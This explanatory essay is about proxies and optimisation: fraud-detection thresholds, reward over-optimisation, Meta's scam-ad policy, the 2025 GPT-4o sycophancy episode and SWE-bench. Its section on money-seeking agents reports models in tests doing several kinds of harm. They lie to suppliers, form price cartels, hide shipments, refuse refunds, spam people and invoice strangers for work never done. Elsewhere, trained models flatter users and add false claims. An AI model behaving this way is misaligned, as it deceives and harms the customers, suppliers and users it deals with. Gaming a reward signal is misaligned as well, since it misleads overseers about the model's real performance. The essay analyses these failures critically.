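The break-even rule uses the fraud rate the shop sees now. In the four-band example, accepting the 5% band adds $16,800, but thieves may hear that the shop has become easier to defraud. About 187 extra frauds, at $90 each, would cancel that gain. If they all looked like orders in that band, they would raise its fraud rate to 25%, the shop's limit.

In general, if accepting a band brings in *n* honest orders and *F* existing frauds, and attracts *k* more frauds, the shop gains only if

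*ng* > (*F* + *k*)*l*.

Extra frauds count against the new policy whatever the orders score. Thieves attracted by the policy may also place orders that score 0.2%, which the shop was already accepting, and then the new band's results alone will make the policy look better than it is.

An ordinary A/B test can miss this effect. If the shop relaxes its rules for a random half of customers, thieves attracted by the easier rules don't know which half they will be in, so they will arrive in both groups and the comparison will leave out part of the harm. Changing the policy in some countries and not others would be a better test if thieves stay in one market. Deliveroo's tests of individual rules have the same limitation, because they compared users within the same service.

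Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who can improve honestly, fake their features or give up. In this model, an audit affects their choice only through the chance of detection multiplied by what they lose if caught, so a 10% chance of losing $1,000 deters as much as a 50% chance of losing $200.

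A thief may lose only a few minutes when the shop refuses an order, so the shop can deter many thieves only if it detects a large share of their attempts. Blocking the card and the account would raise the penalty, but would also do more harm to each honest customer flagged by mistake. In the model, combinations of detection rate and penalty that deter equally well can differ in how well they serve people overall.

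Chica, Hernández and colleagues (2021), in *An Evolutionary Game Model for Understanding Fraud in Consumption Taxes*, used tax declarations by businesses in the Canary Islands to calibrate a model of value added tax fraud. In the model, raising the perceived risk of inspection for small transactions reduced fraud more efficiently than raising it for large ones. A rule based only on the cost of each review would instead focus on large transactions. With the costs used earlier for FraudFox, orders below about $5.56 always pass, so a thief who knew this could place any number of them without being stopped. However, tax evaders have registered businesses and can face penalties, so the result may not carry over to anonymous card thieves.

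These studies give reasons to expect that a more tolerant shop would attract more thieves, but none measures how many more. A shop that relaxes its limit should therefore do so gradually and count attempted frauds as well as successful ones.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Language models give more controlled evidence about hard optimisation, because researchers can track both the proxy and a better measure throughout training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward model or an AI judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of answer that score highly.

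Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for these experiments in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a proxy on its preferences and optimised answers against the proxy. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the distance from the original model, then fell. They measured this distance by how much the probabilities of the model's answers had changed.

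Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. With *M* comparisons between answers and a distance of *K* from the original model, they found that the gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model, and this formula fitted the peak gold scores closely. This 500-fold increase in data raises √log *M* by only about 40%, so more data allows harder optimisation, but with sharply diminishing returns. They model the problem as choosing among options with normally distributed values using imperfect comparisons, much like the shop's choice among 100 rule changes.

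Optimising a proxy doesn't always improve the true reward at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a model with only a few possible outputs. With one proxy, selecting harder for a high proxy score raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 before it fell towards 0.10. With another, whose largest error was on an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start. Restricting the system to a limited family of changes kept the true reward at 0.60 with the first proxy but let it fall to 0.04 with the second, because staying close to familiar behaviour gives little protection when the error is on an output that is already common.

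A recent experiment found the rise and fall with a current training method. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using a cheap AI judge to score its answers against checklists. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one costing 20 times as much graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

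A constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose. Both judges used the same checklists for these questions, so the gap between their scores shows disagreement about whether an answer met the criteria. Neither score would reflect a fault that the checklists left out.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues dropped a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. This works a little like using several proxies in turn. On science questions, dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16 points from its peak, so stopping at the peak would have helped far more, but finding the peak required the expensive judge.

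### Stopping and revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the proxy as conditions change. At each stage, it should include the attributes where an extra unit of resources does the most good and the least good, all else equal. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a small amount of resources does four times as much good when spent on *y* as on *x*, so optimising the new proxy would move resources back to *y*. Under their assumptions, repeating this process leads to the best possible state.

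Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on the true value, and that anyone who could do so would have little need for a proxy. Neth suggests a more modest approach, which is to stop optimising when the true value starts to fall and then try to build a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the true value is rising or falling, although even that can be hard to judge when effects are delayed or something else is causing the decline.

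Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested both stopping training early and revising the proxy. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan AI safety experiments, using a stronger model in place of a human expert. They measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. Training on an unrevised proxy and stopping when the expert's score fell achieved 8% of that improvement for stories and 39% for experiment plans.

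They then tried rewriting the proxy's grading instructions after each stop, using new expert feedback. This raised the result for stories to about 35% with a fiftieth of the expert samples, and most of that gain came from the first revision. For experiment plans, the revised proxy did no better than the unrevised one. Training the proxy itself on the expert's written feedback at regular intervals worked much better, achieving about 80% for stories with up to 20 times fewer expert samples and 100% for experiment plans with ten times fewer.

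A proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores went wrong within 200 steps of each revision. A positive correlation between the proxy's scores and the expert's didn't guarantee that further training would help. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, so they checked for it often. In the versions with rewritten instructions, they used most of the expert samples for these checks and for choosing between proxies. They ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and the "expert" was an AI model.

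A shop can use the same approach, replacing the expert with its random sample of accepted orders and a group of customers kept under the old policy. But its feedback is much slower. If it adjusts its threshold every month and chargebacks take three months to arrive, it will have made three more changes before it can judge the first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of steady improvement holds only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to revise its proxy, so the shop should wait for the results of one change before making the next.

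## When profit is a poor stand-in for the purpose

The shop has judged other measures by profit, so a threshold that maximised accuracy or F1 was a mistake because it earned the shop less money. But profit is also a proxy, and it counts only the gains and losses that reach the company's own accounts. A company can therefore choose the threshold that maximises its profit while other people bear the losses from its errors.

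### When somebody else bears the loss

The break-even rule used *l*, the shop's own loss from a fraud. Suppose instead that a fraud causes a total loss *L*, and the company that decides whether to let the payment through bears a share *k* of it. Accepting a payment then earns the company (1 − *p*)*g* − *pkL* on average, so it should accept when

*p* < *g*/(*g* + *kL*).

Take a payment company that earns $1 on a genuine payment, where each fraudulent payment loses somebody $500.

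| Share of the loss the company bears | Highest chance of fraud it should accept |
|---|---|
| All | 0.2% |
| Half | 0.4% |
| None | No limit |

Now suppose 10,000 payments each have a 0.3% chance of fraud. The 9,970 genuine ones earn the company $9,970, and the 30 frauds lose $15,000. A company that bears the whole loss refuses these payments. A company that bears half accepts them and makes $2,470, while the victims lose $7,500. Together, the company and the victims lose $5,030.

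That total leaves out the honest customers, who presumably benefit when their payments go through. If each genuine payment is worth another $1 to the customer, accepting all 10,000 produces an overall gain of $4,940, and the best limit for everyone together is about 0.4%. The company that bears half the loss would then happen to choose the right limit, while the one that bears all of it would refuse too many payments, so making a company pay for every fraud doesn't guarantee the right limit either.

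Better machine learning can't fix this problem, because the scores in the example are already calibrated and each company applies the right formula for its own costs.

### Meta and scam advertising

An advertising platform is in a stranger position than a shop, because fraudsters pay it. If a fraudulent advertiser brings in revenue *r*, the rule becomes

*p* < *g*/(*g* + *kL* − *r*),

and a platform whose share of the harm is smaller than *r* maximises profit by keeping every advertiser.

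In November 2025, Reuters published an investigation of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, using the company's internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints it with a December follow-up. According to the documents, Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans an advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%.

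If Meta could only ban an advertiser or leave it alone, banning at a 95% probability of fraud would maximise profit when losing a genuine advertiser cost 19 times as much as keeping a fraudulent one. But in 2024 Meta also began charging suspected fraudsters below that limit more to win an ad auction, which it calls a penalty bid. This reduces the number of scam ads that users see, but Meta keeps the extra money from the ads that still run. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

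Meta set looser limits for big customers. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. This pattern follows from the formula if Meta earns more from a large advertiser but most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the company later found that the true figure was lower but declined to provide it.

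Meta also limited how much revenue its staff could give up. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, about $135 million. If the 10% projection was right, that amount was roughly 1.5% of Meta's revenue from ads for scams and banned goods. If the true share was half as large, it was 3%. The allowance also had to cover legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

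The documents contain a version of the comparison between *kL* and *r*. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. Its staff calculated in November 2024 that scam ads with a higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. Fines alone therefore gave the company little financial reason to remove those ads. According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was company policy.

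Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have detected more fraud. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

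### When a fine changes the calculation

A third Reuters story, republished as Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), describes what happened when a government made it more expensive to keep fraudulent advertisers. Meta had estimated that verifying every advertiser's identity worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or almost $8 billion based on 2024 revenue. It chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

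Taiwan then ordered large platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply before the deadline.

Taiwan's digital ministry says that stricter regulation over the past year cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the ministry counted particular kinds of scam and had also introduced its own detection system and a reporting portal.

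Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often to users outside Taiwan, which recovered much of the lost revenue. As Meta's staff noted, this also moved the harm to those users, so much of the benefit to Taiwan was a loss to other countries. A fine in one country changes *k* only in that country.

Regulators also need a way to measure fraud, and a company has a financial reason to do well on whatever they measure. Japanese officials checked for scams by searching Meta's public library of ads. Meta's staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. According to the internal documents, the aim was to make such ads hard for "regulators, investigators and journalists" to find. Stone replied that the deletions weren't misleading, because they also removed the ads from the platforms. The deletions did remove real scams,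 but they made the search results a poor sample of the remaining ads. Japan didn't impose the verification rule that Meta had feared.

Meta also cites a fall in user reports of scams, which Stone put at 58% over 18 months. That may be because there were fewer scams, or because people who expected no response stopped reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages.

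### What courts and regulators have done since

Regulators have mostly asked questions so far. After the first reports, two American senators urged the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, and the European Commission formally asked Meta how it manages scam ads. In December 2025 the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, accusing it of knowingly exposing users to fraud and profiting from it. Meta denies the accusations.

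Private lawsuits against Meta over scam ads have gone badly for the plaintiffs. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed one in June. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed two more over schemes that cost investors nearly $30 million, finding that federal securities law barred such state-law claims. That ruling concerns who can sue and under which law, so it doesn't settle whether Meta acted well.

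In another ongoing case, Meta argued in September 2026 that its terms of service don't promise to keep users from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). The same month, three users filed a class action over fraudulent cryptocurrency ads. They allege that Meta actively helped to create, place and target the ads, which would make it more than a host for other people's content (Kitson, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*, 2026).

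### Rules that decide who pays

Card payments show how much a threshold depends on law and contract. McKenzie traces the shop's liability for stolen cards to American regulation, which limits the cardholder's share to $50 (an amount banks almost always waive), and to card-network rules, which let the bank recover the loss from the shop. McKenzie attributes the $50 limit to Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, but the $50 limit for credit cards is in Regulation Z.

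Profit works fairly well as a target for a shop's fraud detector because the business that chooses the threshold also pays for most of the detector's mistakes. McKenzie makes an exception for cases such as identity theft, where companies can "spend other people's risk budgets", and sees a larger role for regulation there.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of a different kind of fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the reimbursement, which is capped at £85,000 per claim. The receiving bank now has a reason to look for accounts that criminals use. But a bank that considers only its own half of the loss still sets its limit about twice as high as it would if it bore the whole loss, as in the 0.2% and 0.4% example.

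Britain's payments regulator reported that victims got back 86% of the money lost in cases covered by the rule during its first three months. In 2023, under a mostly voluntary system, they got back 67% of all such losses. These figures show that the rule shifted losses away from victims, but they don't show that it reduced fraud. The trade body UK Finance reported that cases fell by 8% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while the amount stolen rose by about 12%. Without a comparison group, neither change can be attributed to the rule.

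Card networks use limits instead of reimbursement. Visa adds up the frauds banks report and the payments customers dispute, then divides by the number of payments. It announced a limit of 1.5% for merchants in the United States, Canada and Europe from April 2026, down from 2.2%. The limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 reported frauds and disputes a month, so it wouldn't affect the shop with 10,000 orders.

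The network's limit would affect a software company with the same mix of orders but 100 times as many. That company earned most by accepting every order, with fraud at 1.93% of orders. A fraud that a bank reports and the cardholder also disputes counts twice, which would put the company's rate at nearly 3.9%. Accepting orders only up to the 5% band would lower the rate to about 1.1%, but would cut profit by $10,200 per 10,000 orders. The limit overrides the company's break-even point to protect banks and cardholders, who bear costs that the company's profit leaves out.

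### Language models told to make money

A fraud detector can only accept or refuse an order. A language model working as an agent can also write emails, set prices and negotiate, so it has many more ways to serve its owner badly or harm other people when its target is profit.

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the first simulated version of this job, had similar results. The best models ran a vending machine at a profit most of the time, but every model had some runs in which it forgot orders or misread delivery dates and never recovered.

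Later models have become much better at running a vending machine. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run one in San Francisco. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers can demand refunds. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. In an "arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can trade or cooperate, but each gets its own score.

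Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports both earnings and conduct. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
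| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

The highest earner never lied, so misconduct wasn't necessary for success, but it could still be profitable. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price.

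The effect of misconduct on earnings is hard to separate from the effect of skill. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that this model behaved better than its recent predecessors and earned less. Honesty may have reduced its earnings, but the model also did worse than expected on an unrelated test, so lower skill may be part of the reason. A later model, Fable 5, returned to deceptive negotiation, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations.

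TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that a simulation doesn't prove the model would behave the same way in a live business. The test also removes much of what makes honesty profitable. The business ends after a year, so angering a customer in December has almost no effect on profit, and no court will punish a cartel. A model may also treat the exercise as a game. Still, the instructions rewarded only money, and few owners would want a real agent to lie to suppliers, even if they had forgotten to forbid it.

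### Agents with real money

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, told them to make as much money as possible, and left them running for 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. The researchers cancelled the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Together, the seven models earned nothing and spent almost $3,200, mostly on their own running costs.

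In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 and 77 hours for each business. All 15 businesses lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the rules prohibited unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
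|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The model that sold nothing ranked first on profit because it spent the least, and a business that did nothing would have beaten it. Over 77 hours, profit mostly measures how little a business has invested. A longer test could show whether the Claude businesses were worse or had spent money early to win customers who would have returned.

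In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents, many of which went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, and that the options for doing so were often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. The result depends on the researchers having provided those options.

### Training on sales and votes

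The agents in these tests were told to make money. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) instead studied what happens when models are trained for commercial success. It used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, explained what they thought of each and chose one. The researchers trained the model on the winning version. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared the trained models with the originals on new cases, and used a larger model to check for false claims and other harmful content. The table gives results for the variant with comments. A gain of 5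 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against the original.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

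False content increased in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The simulated buyers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't catch invented details, and nothing in the training discouraged them.

The sales result is weaker than the percentages suggest. With 1,024 test products, Qwen's rise amounts to about four extra misleading pitches and Llama's to about three. Qwen also barely got better at selling, so its false claims weren't helping it much. The social media results are larger, but they go in opposite directions for the two models.

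"Sales" here also means comparisons won. In a test with human participants, people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, which shows that the persuasion worked on real readers. But nobody bought anything, so no buyer could return a watch case after discovering that it wasn't silicone. Training on profit after returns would penalise some of these lies, but training on clicks or first purchases would not.

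### The case for profit as the target

The best argument for profit is that it reflects many things customers care about without anyone having to list them. In the case of returns, a shop that insults honest customers loses sales, and one that ships faulty goods pays for refunds. Profit also puts all of these in one unit, so a team doesn't have to keep renegotiating the trade-offs between them.

Profit is also harder to fake than most other proxies. A model can raise clicks by confusing people, as Bing's faulty search results did, but it can't easily keep making money from customers who are free to leave. Meta's spokesman relied on a version of this argument when he said that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want scams on the platform. If enough of them left because of scams, even a company that cared only about long-run profit would remove the scams.

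Meta's documents suggest that users harmed by scam ads may not leave. In 2022 the company classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem that made for a bad user experience. A person who loses their savings to an ad may keep using Facebook to talk to friends, so the loss hardly affects Meta's revenue. Harm to customers reduces profit only when they notice it, know whom to blame and have somewhere else to go.

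Milton Friedman's 1970 defence of profit as the sole responsibility of business came with the condition that companies pursue it within the rules of the game, without deception or fraud. That condition excludes much of what the agents on Vending-Bench did. It also assumes that somebody else sets the rules, but a company that maximises profit has a reason to influence them, since lobbying to keep *k* low can be cheaper than preventing fraud. Meta's documents describe staff celebrating delays to verification rules in several countries, though Stone disputes that the company tried to stall regulation.

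People who accept these objections still disagree about the remedy. Some would make the company pay for the harm, as Britain does with bank transfers, and then let it maximise profit. This works best when someone can trace each loss and put a price on it. Others would forbid certain conduct however profitable it is, as Andon Labs did when it banned unsolicited sales messages. A prohibition suits harms that are hard to trace or compensate, but someone has to anticipate them. Taiwan's fine put a price on the conduct, but it was so large that it worked as a prohibition.

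An owner can get some idea of how far to trust profit by recalculating the limit with other people's losses included. The $100 shop already pays for the stolen goods and the chargeback fee, $90 in all. If the owner adds $15 per fraud for the cardholder's time and worry, the limit falls from 25% to about 22%, and the shop's decisions on the four bands of orders stay the same. The payment company that bears none of a $500 loss has no limit when it counts only its own profit, but including that loss gives it a limit of 0.2%.

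## Approval ratings and benchmark scores for language models

Vending-Bench measured a model's performance by its bank balance. Most people use language models as assistants that answer questions, draft text or write code, and developers want those assistants to be useful. Usefulness can't be read from a bank balance, so developers train assistants on people's ratings of their answers and compare the assistants by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can mark.

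### How ratings become a reward

An assistant starts as a model that has learned to continue text. Its developer trains it on examples of good answers, then uses ratings to improve it further. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a number *r*, so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

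1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

The fraud detector gets its scores from the same kind of formula, and training minimises log loss in both cases. The difference is that the label here is "a person preferred this answer" instead of "a chargeback followed".

Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to raise its score from the reward model. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, multiplied by a number β. The assistant that does best under this rule multiplies the original odds of writing A instead of B by

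e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β).

Suppose people who ask about a business plan prefer a flattering answer to an honest one 60% of the time. The flattering answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the original model flattered half of these people, the trained one flatters 60% of them when β is 1 and 98% when β is 0.1. A slight preference among raters can therefore lead the assistant to flatter almost every time. Lowering β is one way to optimise a proxy harder, and harder optimisation eventually made the answers worse in the experiments on reward models.

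People also rate an answer within seconds, usually before they find out whether the advice worked, so a bad answer can look good to them. Similarly, a fraudulent order looks like a sale until the bank reverses the payment.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this kind of training went wrong in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

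OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of a user, and gave it fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

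Suppose the main training signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and the user approval signal scores the flattering one 0.3 higher. If the approval signal has a share *w* of the total weight, the honest answer leads by 0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.3*w*, which is positive only while *w* is below 40%. Two changes that each give the approval signal 25% of the weight would both pass when tested separately, but together they would give it 50%, and training would start to favour flattery.

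Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage it. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

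OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to act on good numbers or a few people's unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was not working as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

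The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures (thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage) rewarded much the same thing as the new training signal. The shop has this problem when it tests a fraud model on the same faulty labels it used for training.

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer A/B test might have helped, but only if OpenAI had measured something other than approval.

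The company then changed its release process. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also added sycophancy tests, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let some users opt in to an early trial. Someone still has to decide how serious a tester's concerns must be to outweigh a good A/B result.

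### When return visits become a target

Later reporting suggests that the evidence in favour of the update included return rates as well as ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure inside the company.

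OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks whether users return because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but people may also return because they feel lonely or because the assistant keeps flattering them. The return rate counts all of these visits equally. Bing's query count was similarly misleading because it rose when the search results broke.

Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because people who were already struggling may have used it more.

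Serious harm to a small group can also barely change an average rating. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given sample of conversations. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people, and the average rating would hardly move even if the new version made all of their symptoms worse. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died.

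The version that OpenAI restored in April was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and handled signs of distress better, but some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One of the goals in the accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

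A growth target gives staff a reason to prefer the warmer of two models when harm is harder to count than visits, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI gave up safety to meet the target. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal article which reports that some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. The article also says that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on users' preferences improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users' approval of a model could therefore rise without much improvement in its ability.

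American states have since made engagement a legal issue. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued in October. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Arizona accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged use, including by minors. No court has ruled on these claims.

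*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built in protections for children and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Readers can infer little from this average about the heaviest users, who are the main subject of the lawsuits.

The most recent evidence on current models concerns bad advice in general, not just flattery. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a November report in the Times. OpenAI's behaviour team had reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and warned that the chatbot could inflame a user's emotions, start analysing before it knew enough, and give definite answers to questions like whether an ex-partner will love someone again. The review lists kinds of failure but not how often they occur, so it can't show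 whether models flatter people less than they did in 2025. OpenAI says it is working with mental health experts on a test for such conversations.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Code seems easier to evaluate, because a computer can run it and check the result. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main coding benchmarks, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). According to the research group Epoch AI, the benchmark then runs tests that failed before the real fix and should now pass, as well as tests that passed before and should still pass.

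A project's maintainers decide what goes into it and will have to read, extend and repair the code for years, so they also care whether the code is clear, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated parts alone.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared SWE-bench test results with the judgments of project maintainers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and said whether they would accept each patch into the project or ask for changes. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

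The five models passed the tests on about 56% of their attempts, but maintainers would have accepted about 21% of all attempts.

That comparison is unfair to the models, because maintainers also reject patches written by people. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24 points. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

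Dividing by 0.68 gives the true share of good patches only if maintainers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work. The raw figures imply that maintainers accepted about 37% of the patches that had passed, and the adjustment raises this to 55%. If maintainers also accepted one bad patch in ten, the true share would be about 47%.

Some rejections were for poor style, but others were for more serious faults, including patches that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. So the tests missed some functional errors too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests can also reject a working fix if they were written to check a different one. METR found this on only one of the 27 problems for which maintainers looked at failed patches.

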